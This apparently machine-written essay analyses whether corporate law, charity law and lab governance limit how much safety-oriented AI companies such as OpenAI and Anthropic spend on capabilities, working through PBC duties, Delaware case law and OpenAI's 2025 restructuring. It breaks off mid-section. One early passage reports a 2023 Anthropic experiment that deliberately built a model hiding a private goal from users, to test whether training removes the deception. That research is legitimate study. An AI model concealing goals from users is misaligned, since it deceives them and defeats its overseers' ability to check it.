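# Legal and governance limits on how much safety-oriented AI labs invest in capabilities

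## What is to be limited, and by what kind of rule

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have written a public purpose into their founding documents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that surpasses human intelligence) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a business corporation whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Both companies spend very large and growing sums on making their models more capable. In October 2026, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers handle it irresponsibly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

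It is less clear than the founding documents of safety-oriented AI labs suggest whether the law or the labs' own governance limits their spending on capabilities. A limit might come from directors' duties under company law, from promises the labs have published, or from the older rules for trustees, charities, banks and dangerous activities.

### Capability investment

Capability investment is the money, computing power and staff that a company devotes to making its AI models more capable, as opposed to safer. It is hard to measure because the same chips and people, and often the same experiments, serve both purposes.

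Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, planned a version of Claude with a private goal that it would hide from its users. His team wanted to test whether a standard training method, which uses human judgments of a model's answers to steer its behaviour, would remove the deception. Almost everyone would call this safety research, but it needs a highly capable model to start from, and labs use the same training method both to make their models safer and to improve them generally.

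Anthropic draws a broader argument from this overlap. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, a draft of the company's prospectus claimed that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. The claim has some merit, since some dangerous behaviour may only appear in more powerful models. But it can't serve as the basis for a limit on spending, because if a stronger model counts as a safety expense, a lab can book any training run as safety.

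Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public track how labs allocate their computing power, and in September 2026 the company published figures for its own research. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, and 12% within the research that AI systems carried out themselves, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. The company calls this conservative, which seems fair, but the 6% depends on that rule, and another lab could choose a different one. The figure also covers only one week and excludes the computing power that serves paying customers. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, as The Indian Express'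 *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) noted, though the company acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for finite computing power, funds and skilled researchers.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that could support a voluntary or legal cap. They wanted it to meet three criteria: cutting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress; it should still work when companies relabel their projects to escape it; and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it classifies a given activity. They note that simply counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three. They prefer a narrower definition because companies could then use their remaining computing power on safety, and because outside access to models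 spreads power and information. In unclear cases, they would rather count a harmless activity than miss one that speeds up progress, and they say the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure.

The line between capability and safety seems to be a matter of convention, and somebody has to draw it for a purpose. A limit on capability investment is therefore only as good as whoever decides the hard cases, and a company that decides its own has considerable discretion over what the limit covers.

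### The legal forms of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, which has no shareholders and nobody entitled to take out profits. Its certificate of incorporation, the document filed to legally create a US corporation, stated that the organisation did not exist "for the private gain of any person" and that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose (quoted in Latsonas, 2026, *The Punctilio of Humanity*).

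Donations proved a poor way to fund frontier models, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. It capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, with any surplus meant for the nonprofit. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quotes the arm's operating agreement, under which the duty to the mission and to OpenAI's published principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The cap set a numerical limit on investors' returns but did not limit the company's spending, and its purpose was to bring in more capital to spend.

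In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 under outside pressure, and completed a different restructuring in October 2025 after agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors. According to Latsonas, Microsoft holds roughly 27% of the shares and employees and other investors hold 47%, which leaves about a quarter for the Foundation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that the Foundation also kept the Safety and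 Security Committee, which oversees safety across the group.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, not a nonprofit, out of concern that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Willison (2026) quotes the purpose in its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The company later changed the wording, and the version in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, calls for the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects the majority of Anthropic's directors.

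Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering and a private placement together raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) put Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027.

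xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also briefly tried an unusual corporate form. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) traces the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to concerns over AI safety. xAI incorporated in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation (Nevada's counterpart to the PBC) a month later and ended that status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, it kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025, before the change became public. Meta is an ordinary for-profit company, and Google DeepMind belongs to one.

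### Certificates, charters, frameworks and pledges

People who argue about what these labs "promised" often run together documents of very different legal weight.

The certificate of incorporation carries the most legal weight. In a PBC, it names the public benefit that directors must consider, and amending it generally requires votes of both the board and the stockholders. That makes it harder to change than a web page, but not especially hard. xAI, for example, was a benefit corporation for only thirteen months. The purposes in these certificates are also very broad. "Responsible development" doesn't specify an amount of spending, and a board could cite the phrase to justify a larger budget as easily as a smaller one.

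The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018, not its certificate of incorporation, which lawyers often call a "charter". In its stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. The 2019 operating agreement gave the Charter's principles priority over profit, so the Charter had some contractual footing for investors in the capped-profit arm.

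A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards must be in place before it trains or releases a model of given abilities. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs, gives the new version a close reading in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and treats it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change the contents at any time. He does see some substance in it, particularly the regular risk reports and the points at which the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto a big advance in capability. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a public archive of goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". For example, the company set a goal in February on testing its safeguards against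 misuse, with a deadline of January 2027, and marked it as complete in October. The archive lets outsiders see when a goal has changed but doesn't stop the company from changing it.

Public pledges made in interviews, blog posts or speeches are weaker still. In 2019 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on a podcast that the goal was not to be the ones to build AGI but to make sure it went well for the world. Such a remark is not binding on its own. But Frazier argues that these statements can matter legally, because courts in California and Delaware may consider outside evidence when deciding whether an organisation has kept to its founding purposes. On that view, Brockman's remark could help a court interpret the mission in OpenAI's certificate, but it could hardly add a spending limit that the certificate lacks.

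### What directors owe

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of someone who manages another's interests to act with care and loyalty. Directors owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and give each decision real attention. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests ahead of those of the corporation and its stockholders. Latsonas illustrates loyalty with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, an old New York case about two partners in a property lease. One partner quietly took a valuable new deal with the landlord for himself, and the court held that he should have told the other and let him share in it.

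Courts rarely second-guess the content of business decisions, and buying more chips is a typical one. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that a board made a proper decision if it informed itself, had no personal stake and acted in good faith, even if the decision later turns out badly.

Delaware law requires the directors of a PBC to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate. The law doesn't rank the three, and Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. (Under a special rule at OpenAI, the mission is meant to come first in safety and security decisions.) The OpenAI Charter's language goes further, declaring that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Latsonas doubts that a duty so broad can constrain anyone,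 and the examples above show why. A partner in a lease can identify the person he has cheated, but a director with a duty to "humanity" can't tell from that word whether to favor the patients who might gain from a stronger model next year or the bystanders it might harm.

### Ceilings, conditions and standards of conduct

A limit on capability investment could take one of three forms.

A ceiling sets a maximum amount. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs log and disclose what they use their computing power for, and then shrink the share that goes to capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. A ceiling is easy to state and requires no judgment about any particular model. However, it depends entirely on an accurate count of how computing power is used. It also doesn't account for what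 a lab does with its capabilities share, so a reckless lab at 20% would comply even though a careful one at 21% would not.

A condition bars a lab from proceeding until a requirement is met. Safety frameworks mostly work this way, with a safeguard as the requirement. The stop-and-assist clause is also a condition, but its triggering event stops spending instead of allowing it. Conditions are tied more directly to the danger than ceilings are, but they don't limit the amount spent. Once the safeguard is in place, the lab may spend whatever it can raise. Much therefore depends on who certifies that the requirement has been met, and on whether the same people can rewrite it.

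A standard of conduct describes how a decision-maker must behave, such as by spending only as a prudent person would. The best-developed example is the prudence standard, the duty of a trustee or charity manager to invest with the care, skill and caution that the fund's purposes call for. The PBC's balancing duty is a much looser standard of conduct. Standards can cover decisions that nobody foresaw when writing them. But a board can't be sure in advance what a standard forbids, and somebody else, usually a court, has to judge the board's conduct, usually years later.

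Accident law has a related distinction between the care people take in a risky activity and the activity level, which is how much of it they do. A speed limit makes each car journey safer without reducing the number of journeys. Conditions mostly affect care, while ceilings affect the activity level. A standard of conduct could in principle affect both, if whoever applies it is willing to ask whether a prudent board would have trained the model at all.

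### A training run before the board

An invented case makes it possible to compare these rules on the same facts. Every figure in it is made up.

A company's board must approve or reject a training run with an expected profit of $4 billion. The staff estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model does $10 trillion of harm to outsiders. Extra safeguards, including a delay, would cost $2 billion and halve that chance. The company is worth $500 billion. A rival would train a similar model soon after.

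Multiplying the harm by its probability gives the expected harm:

| Choice | Expected profit | Expected harm to outsiders | Profit less harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train without the extra safeguards | $4 billion | $10 billion | −$6 billion |
| Train with the extra safeguards | $2 billion | $5 billion | −$3 billion |
| Do not train | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out the rival and anything outsiders might gain from the model. If everyone's losses count equally, the safeguards are well worth their cost, since they cost $2 billion and reduce expected harm by $5 billion. Not training at all is better still, provided the rival doesn't cause the same harm anyway.

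The disaster would cause a loss of $10 trillion, twenty times what the company is worth, but shareholders can't lose more than the company's full value. Their expected loss from the disaster is therefore at most $0.5 billion. The safeguards would halve that, saving shareholders at most $0.25 billion, but would cost $2 billion. A board that considered only its shareholders' money would train the model and skip the safeguards.

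Companies do face roughly this kind of decision. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The rival is realistic too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document as showing that Anthropic would slow the general pace of its work only as part of an industry-wide effort.

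The least realistic part of the invented case is the precise probability of 1 in 1,000. Informed people's estimates of such probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, and there is no accepted method for resolving the disagreement. In this case, the answer changes at 1 in 2,500, where the expected harm of the run without safeguards equals its profit. A director who honestly believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 would expect $1 billion of harm against $4 billion of profit, and would not think it worth spending $2 billion on safeguards to reduce the expected harm by $0.5 billion.

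## What corporate law asks of a board that decides to spend more

Suppose the board in the invented case approves the training run without the extra safeguards, and a stockholder sues the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so the suit would probably go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company disputes without a jury. The judge would need both the public benefit provisions and the rules for ordinary corporations that they build on.

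### How a judge would review the vote

To overcome the business judgment rule, the stockholder would have to plead facts that cast doubt on whether the directors were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith (Chandler, 2009, *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*).

Directors must consider the important information reasonably available to them. Under the business judgment rule, a court faults them only for gross negligence, which Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P*, likens to recklessness. The hypothetical board has a staff estimate of 1 in 1,000 and a price for the safeguards. If the directors read both and questioned the people who produced them, they were informed, even if they disagreed with the estimate.

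A director has a disqualifying interest if she stands to gain from the vote in a way that stockholders don't, for example because she owns the firm that sells the company its chips. She can usually deal with this by leaving the vote to the other directors. Owning shares in the company itself is not normally a problem, since their value rises and falls with everyone else's.

Chandler's examples of bad faith are acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and knowingly ignoring a duty. A director who sincerely thinks the staff are too pessimistic, and that the true chance is 1 in 10,000, has done none of these, even if that judgment is bad.

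If the stockholder fails on all of this, almost the only argument left to her is waste, meaning an exchange so lopsided that no sensible businessperson could think the company received adequate value. A run with an expected profit of $4 billion is nowhere near waste. The judge would not weigh the costs and harms and rule that the board chose wrongly. Chandler quotes an earlier judge, William Allen, for the rule that directors are not liable for a decision a court considers anywhere from "stupid" to "egregious", as long as they followed a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the company.

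Even directors who failed to inform themselves might owe nothing, because Delaware lets a company include a clause in its certificate of incorporation that exempts directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Citigroup had such a clause. The stockholder could still ask a court to stop the run, but she would have to learn of the vote in time.

A board that chose restraint would get much the same protection, but directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only so far as this benefits the stockholders financially (Cooley, 2026). Since the $2 billion safeguards save the invented company's stockholders at most $0.25 billion, its directors would need to believe that the safeguards bring in at least another $1.75 billion, perhaps by earning customers' trust or heading off hostile regulation. A court would rarely question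 that belief, so in practice an ordinary board can be quite cautious if it justifies its caution by the financial benefit to stockholders.

### Citigroup and the freedom to take risks

The Citigroup case is a good test of how far this deference goes, because the losses were enormous and the warnings were public. By late 2007 the bank had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). In November it estimated that it would write off $8 billion to $11 billion, and in January 2008 it announced a further $18.1 billion in write-offs.

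Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. They pointed to years of "red flags", including a 2005 newspaper column about a housing bubble, the bankruptcies of several subprime lenders, and rating agencies' downgrades of mortgage bonds. They argued that a board with so many financial experts on its risk committee must have ignored the danger deliberately.

Chandler, who then headed the Court of Chancery, dismissed these claims before trial. Citigroup had a system for monitoring risk, as the stockholders admitted, and its risk committee had met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. The red flags were signs of a worsening market, but they didn't show wrongdoing at the bank or that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. The directors' expertise didn't raise the standard they were held to. In Chandler's view, the stockholders had relabelled a complaint about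 bad business decisions as a failure of oversight.

Chandler's broader reasoning is directly relevant to AI. Companies earn returns by taking risks, and a decision with a small chance of a huge loss may have been sensible even if the loss happens. Judges who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. If they held directors liable for "excessive" risk, they would be replacing the board's judgment about how much risk to take with their own. Chandler concluded that losses, "even catastrophic losses", are not evidence of misconduct.

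This reasoning seems to apply more strongly to a training run than to mortgages, because a bank can base its estimates on default rates and market prices. If the invented company trains ten models and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell from that whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 each time. A judge who doubted that she could evaluate Citigroup's estimates should also doubt that she could evaluate this company's.

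But part of Chandler's reasoning doesn't apply to the invented case. He was protecting risk-taking that pays investors on average, and the people who lost money in his case had bought shares in a bank. He defines risk as the chance that an investment's return will differ from what people expected. Most of the $10 trillion in the invented case is damage to people who never bought the company's shares, which that definition doesn't cover. That is a reason to want some other rule to protect them, but it doesn't strengthen the stockholder's claim under this one.

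One claim in the case survived. Chandler was willing to consider whether the multi-million-dollar package that the board gave Charles Prince, the chief executive, when he left was waste. He would not review the decisions that had cost the bank tens of billions.

### The duty to have a monitoring system

The Citigroup stockholders were trying to bring a *Caremark* claim, named after the 1996 case in which Allen made the remark about stupid decisions. The stockholders in that case said the directors should have known that employees were breaking a federal law against payments for patient referrals. Allen treated this differently from a bad decision because the board hadn't decided anything. He said directors could be liable for failing to watch over the company, but only if the failure was sustained or systematic.

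The Delaware Supreme Court later endorsed this in *Stone v. Ritter*, which Chandler quotes. Directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. This makes the breach a form of disloyalty, so a clause excusing carelessness doesn't protect them. The need to prove knowledge also makes the claim very hard to win, and Allen called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

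The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is one of the rare cases in which such a claim got past the first stage. According to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, a 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker, killed three people, and the company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations, but nothing required them to pass on information about food safety. They decided for themselves whether to mention it, according to JD Supra.

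The directors replied that the company had complied with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the court found this insufficient, because nominal compliance didn't show that the board itself was monitoring anything. In the passage it quotes, the court requires only that a board make a good faith effort, "i.e., try", to put a reasonable monitoring system in place.

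An AI company would have an arrangement close to Blue Bell's if its board saw staff test results, such as a finding that a model can help to build a weapon, only when the chief executive chose to share them. A committee that must receive the results on a fixed schedule would probably solve the problem, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's regular risk reports appear to be systems of this kind.

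However, the duty requires a board to receive information and respond to signs of wrongdoing, and sets no numerical standard for risk or spending. A board could hear every quarter that the next run carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, discuss it properly and approve the run each time. The monitoring system would have worked, and the company would have spent a tiny fraction of the $2 billion that the safeguards cost.

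One could argue that a dangerous training run is more like Blue Bell's ice cream or more like Citigroup's mortgages. It resembles the ice cream in that the hazard is physical, falls on the public and comes from the company's main product. But Blue Bell operated under food safety law, and the court wrote of a board's duty to keep informed of "a compliance issue". Where no law covers a hazard, a board has nothing to comply with, and its choice looks more like Citigroup's. Chandler drew much the same line when he separated business risk from fraud and crime. My best guess is that a board with no channel for safety results is in the same position as Blue Bell's, while a board that received the results and took the gamble has Citigroup's defence.

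Directors may not choose to break the law even when the fine is smaller than the profit, because intending to break the law is bad faith. If a statute required the $2 billion safeguards, the hypothetical board couldn't choose to pay a $100 million penalty instead. A legal limit on training would bind directors in the same way, but corporate law doesn't set one.

### Losses outside the company

The stockholder, who has so far complained about harm to the company, might have a better argument if she could complain about harm to everything else she owns. Most large investors hold shares across the whole market. If a fund owned 0.1% of the invented company and 0.1% of every other business, its share of the expected profit from the unsafeguarded run would be $4 million. If all the expected harm fell on businesses in its portfolio, its share of the harm would be $10 million, so it would want the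 board to turn the run down.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that the directors owed their duties to investors who held diversified portfolios, and so could not enrich Meta by damaging the wider economy. The Court of Chancery rejected this argument. In a sentence that Cook quotes, the court said directors must seek long-term value for stockholders from "the specific firm that the directors serve".

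The practical argument for this rule is that stockholders own different things, and a director can't run one company for the benefit of thousands of different portfolios. But in the invented case, the rule means that at an ordinary corporation the $10 billion of expected harm counts only to the extent that it hurts the company through lawsuits, lost customers or regulation.

### The three-way balance

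The public benefit corporation (PBC) form changes whose interests count. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is meant to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". A public benefit can be a positive effect on people other than stockholders or a reduction in negative effects on them, so preventing an AI disaster qualifies.

Sections 362 and 365 both use the word "shall", so the board has a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the named public benefit and "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct".

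The statute sets no weights, though, and the decision in the invented case depends on them. This calculation excludes the stockholders' own loss in the disaster and any good the model might do. If the directors count a dollar of harm to outsiders as a full dollar, they should not train. If they count it as ten cents, the run without safeguards scores $3 billion, the run with them scores $1.5 billion and not training scores zero. Above forty cents, not training scores highest, and below it, training without safeguards does. The run with safeguards is never the best option, because the safeguards halve the profit as well as the harm. A director who chose twenty cents and one who chose eighty would reach opposite decisions, and both could say that they had balanced the interests.

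Section 365(b) then narrows the duty. Directors don't owe a duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. The board must consider the bystanders who would suffer the $10 trillion loss, but it doesn't owe them the balancing duty.

The same subsection also protects the directors against the stockholders and the company. If a decision involves the balance, the law treats the directors as having satisfied their fiduciary duties so long as the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To win on the last condition, a stockholder has to show that no sensible person would have agreed to the decision, not just that most would have refused.

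*Drakes Landing*, which Cook decided in July 2026, concerned MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students and urgently needed cash. Two of its lenders offered the money on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but never got one. A committee of three disinterested directors hired its own advisers, looked for a better deal and approved the lenders' offer.

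Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders. Cook held that this duty can't apply to a public benefit corporation (PBC), because it contradicts the requirement that a PBC's directors balance stockholders' interests against other interests. He left open whether courts should still review a PBC's sale of control more closely than its other decisions, by asking whether the balance fell within a range of reasonableness. A training run isn't a sale of control, so that closer review would not apply to it.

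The stockholders lost because of section 365(b). They had complained only about the price, and Cook held that anyone claiming directors were uninformed must address all three interests. He read the section's words about a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve as a test for waste, which requires that the company received "nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower had received a loan, so the decision was not waste.

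Under that reading of the last test, a judge applies the waste test and considers only what the company got in return. The judge would not consider harm to outsiders, even though the statute requires directors to do so. This is one trial judge's reading in a dispute about a loan. A higher court might read the words more broadly and ask whether any sensible person running an AI company, looking at all three interests together, would accept $10 billion of expected harm for $4 billion of profit.

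### Permission to hold back, and permission to race

The PBC form therefore permits restraint but does little to require it. The hypothetical board could spend $2 billion on safeguards, or refuse to train, and say openly that it did so for the public, without having to justify the decision in terms of customer trust. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) says directors "can and must" balance the interests. But the board could also approve the training run without safeguards, reasoning that the model will bring in money and help patients, and section 365(b) would protect that decision equally well. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) describes the provision as working much like a business judgment rule written into statute.

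Some recent writers think the PBC form may do net harm. Latsonas expects PBCs to benefit from the form's good reputation while continuing to put stockholders first. He interviewed Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of Patagonia, the clothing company and well-known benefit corporation. Curtis worried that directors can cite several competing aims to shield their decisions from scrutiny, and that they have wide discretion over how they report on their own success. In the invented case, the board could nearly always point to one of its three aims that its decision served. A failure would be easier to see if the board only had to maximise profit.

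Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, an essay on OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form, worries instead about what happens when investors' money becomes scarce. He accepts that a charity or a PBC can make large profits without betraying its purpose, since it has to buy what it needs at market prices. But while the lion may lie down with the lamb for a while, he writes, when food runs short "the lion will eat the lamb". This is a claim about incentives more than law, and Jones admits that one company's history can't settle it. Still, it fits frontier AI fairly well, because each new model needs a great deal of outside capital, and legal permission to disappoint investors is of little use to a board that must raise money from them again next year.

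The strongest reply is that section 365(b) protects only informed decisions, and on Cook's reading a PBC board has to inform itself about the people its conduct affects as well as about price. That requirement helped MPower's directors, whose opponents had ignored two of the three interests, but it could hurt directors who approved a larger training run after a presentation on revenue without asking how the model might affect people. A stockholder who could prove this would have a serious argument that the protection didn't apply. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) therefore warns boards not to treat the ruling as permission to abandon process.

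Stockholders would find it difficult to prove that a board had failed to balance. MPower's stockholders eventually argued that no balancing had taken place, citing the lack of any record of it. Cook replied that they had raised the argument too late and that they bore the burden of proof. They had not used their right to inspect the company's books. PBCs must also report to stockholders at least every two years on their objectives, the standards they use to measure progress and the facts about how well they met those objectives. A report that didn't mention catastrophic risk would be useful evidence, although the board chooses the standards.

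Under section 365(c), if the directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty under the clauses that excuse directors from damages. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself create a conflict. So a stockholder with a large enough stake to sue might persuade a court to stop an uninformed decision, but she would struggle to recover damages from the directors.

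Directors may face more legal risk from failing to monitor the company than from deciding to spend more. Section 365(b) protects decisions, and a board that never set up a channel for safety results has made no decision to protect. Section 365(c) excuses a failure to balance, which is not obviously the same as knowingly failing to oversee the company. If that reading is right, the *Caremark* duty applies in full to a PBC, and Blue Bell's directors would have been no safer if their company had been one. This is only an inference from the wording, but it gives an AI lab's directors a good reason to insist on seeing the test results.

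Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to explicitly require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. Such a committee would make it hard for directors to claim they had not been told about a risk. It would not settle how much risk they should accept, and a committee that heard the estimate of 1 in 1,000 could still recommend the run.

A company can set stricter terms for itself. A failure to balance isn't disloyalty "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides", so founders could write a certificate that exposes directors to damages when they ignore the public. They could also require an outside standard or certification for the company's reports. The statute doesn't require either of these, or the stricter rule that OpenAI adopted for safety and security decisions.

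## OpenAI's duty to consider only its mission on safety decisions

OpenAI has a stricter rule because a charity controls its business. A charity's directors have a legal duty to pursue the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. When OpenAI turned its business into a PBC in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new company keep part of that duty.

### A charity's duty to its purpose

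OpenAI's 2015 certificate gave the nonprofit the purpose of funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. The nonprofit later changed this, and under its 2020 certificate it exists "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. It may also support efforts to develop the technology safely. The host reads out the 2020 certificate in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who opposed the restructuring.

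The 2015 wording describes an activity, and spending more on AI research is an obvious way to carry it out. The 2020 wording describes a result, which OpenAI could achieve without building AGI itself and would fail to achieve if it built an AGI that did enormous harm. But the certificate still names AI research as a means, so the nonprofit's directors don't breach their duty merely by approving a large research budget.

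The leading Delaware case on such duties is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family's charitable foundation. The Delaware Supreme Court held that corporate law governs the directors of a charitable corporation, rather than the stricter rules for trustees. Judges therefore defer to the directors' ordinary decisions much as they would to a business board's. But the court also held that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its limited purpose and protect its assets. A charity has no power to take an action that clearly threatens its purpose, however carefully the directors considered it.

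Some lawyers call this a duty of obedience to the mission and count it as a third fiduciary duty alongside care and loyalty. Others reply that loyalty to a charity already means loyalty to its purpose, so a third duty adds nothing. The disagreement could matter for a director who is honest, well informed and free of conflicts but prefers a different goal, because she is easier to fault if obedience is a separate duty.

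OpenAI has largely settled this point by agreement. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's directors must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", and a separate item requires loyalty and care. This is close to a duty of obedience, though the memorandum doesn't call it that. But the agreement doesn't make the mission more specific. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", which leaves directors with the same difficulty Latsonas found in the OpenAI Charter.

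### What OpenAI agreed with the two states

Before October 2025, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm put the mission before profit in all decisions, so nobody at OpenAI needed to treat safety decisions separately. The nonprofit also fully controlled the arm's management. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign against the restructuring whose authors include Whitmer and a former OpenAI employee, warned in a letter to the attorneys general that a standard PBC would have neither feature. The letter also pointed out that a right to dismiss directors would not fix this, since their replacements would have the same duty to balance profit against the mission and might well make the same choice.

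The attorneys general obtained a compromise, which California recorded in the memorandum and Delaware in a parallel statement. Five of its commitments relate to investment in capabilities.

The PBC must have the same mission as the nonprofit and needs the nonprofit's written approval to change it. The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter, including its stop-and-assist clause, as the principles by which it carries out the mission. Having the same mission has little effect by itself, because a PBC's directors would normally weigh the mission against stockholders' financial interests.

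The second commitment removes that balancing for decisions on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On these, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation and relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate change how a board manages the company.

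The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays with the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee oversees safety processes and practices in model development and deployment. Its chair can't sit on the PBC's board but may attend all board meetings and must receive the information directors regularly get.

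The SSC can also require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum doesn't give the SSC an equally explicit power to halt training.

Finally, the PBC must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission, although Delaware law doesn't require an ordinary PBC to report publicly. But the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to say how much it spends on capabilities or safety.

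Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the new structure a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but a significant downgrade from the old structure. It expressed regret that the mission doesn't come first in decisions outside safety where financial interests might conflict with it, such as lobbying. No one has clearly established whether the training budget counts as a safety decision.

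### Is a training run a safety issue?

The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues". OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the SSC's approval right, or the nonprofit board's September 2024 resolution describing the committee's authority. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general, so the state may know what the term covers, but the public can only interpret the memorandum's wording.

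The best textual argument for including training is that the SSC oversees "model development", which includes training. The committee's power to require risk reduction also extends "up to" halting a release, which suggests that it can order lesser or earlier measures too. Not For Private Gain notes that the attorneys general count every action and decision of SSC members as a safety and security issue. If so, the committee could bring a training run under the rule by considering it. The host of the 80,000 Hours interview similarly reasoned that members with full discretion to define safety could impose almost any constraint on releases.

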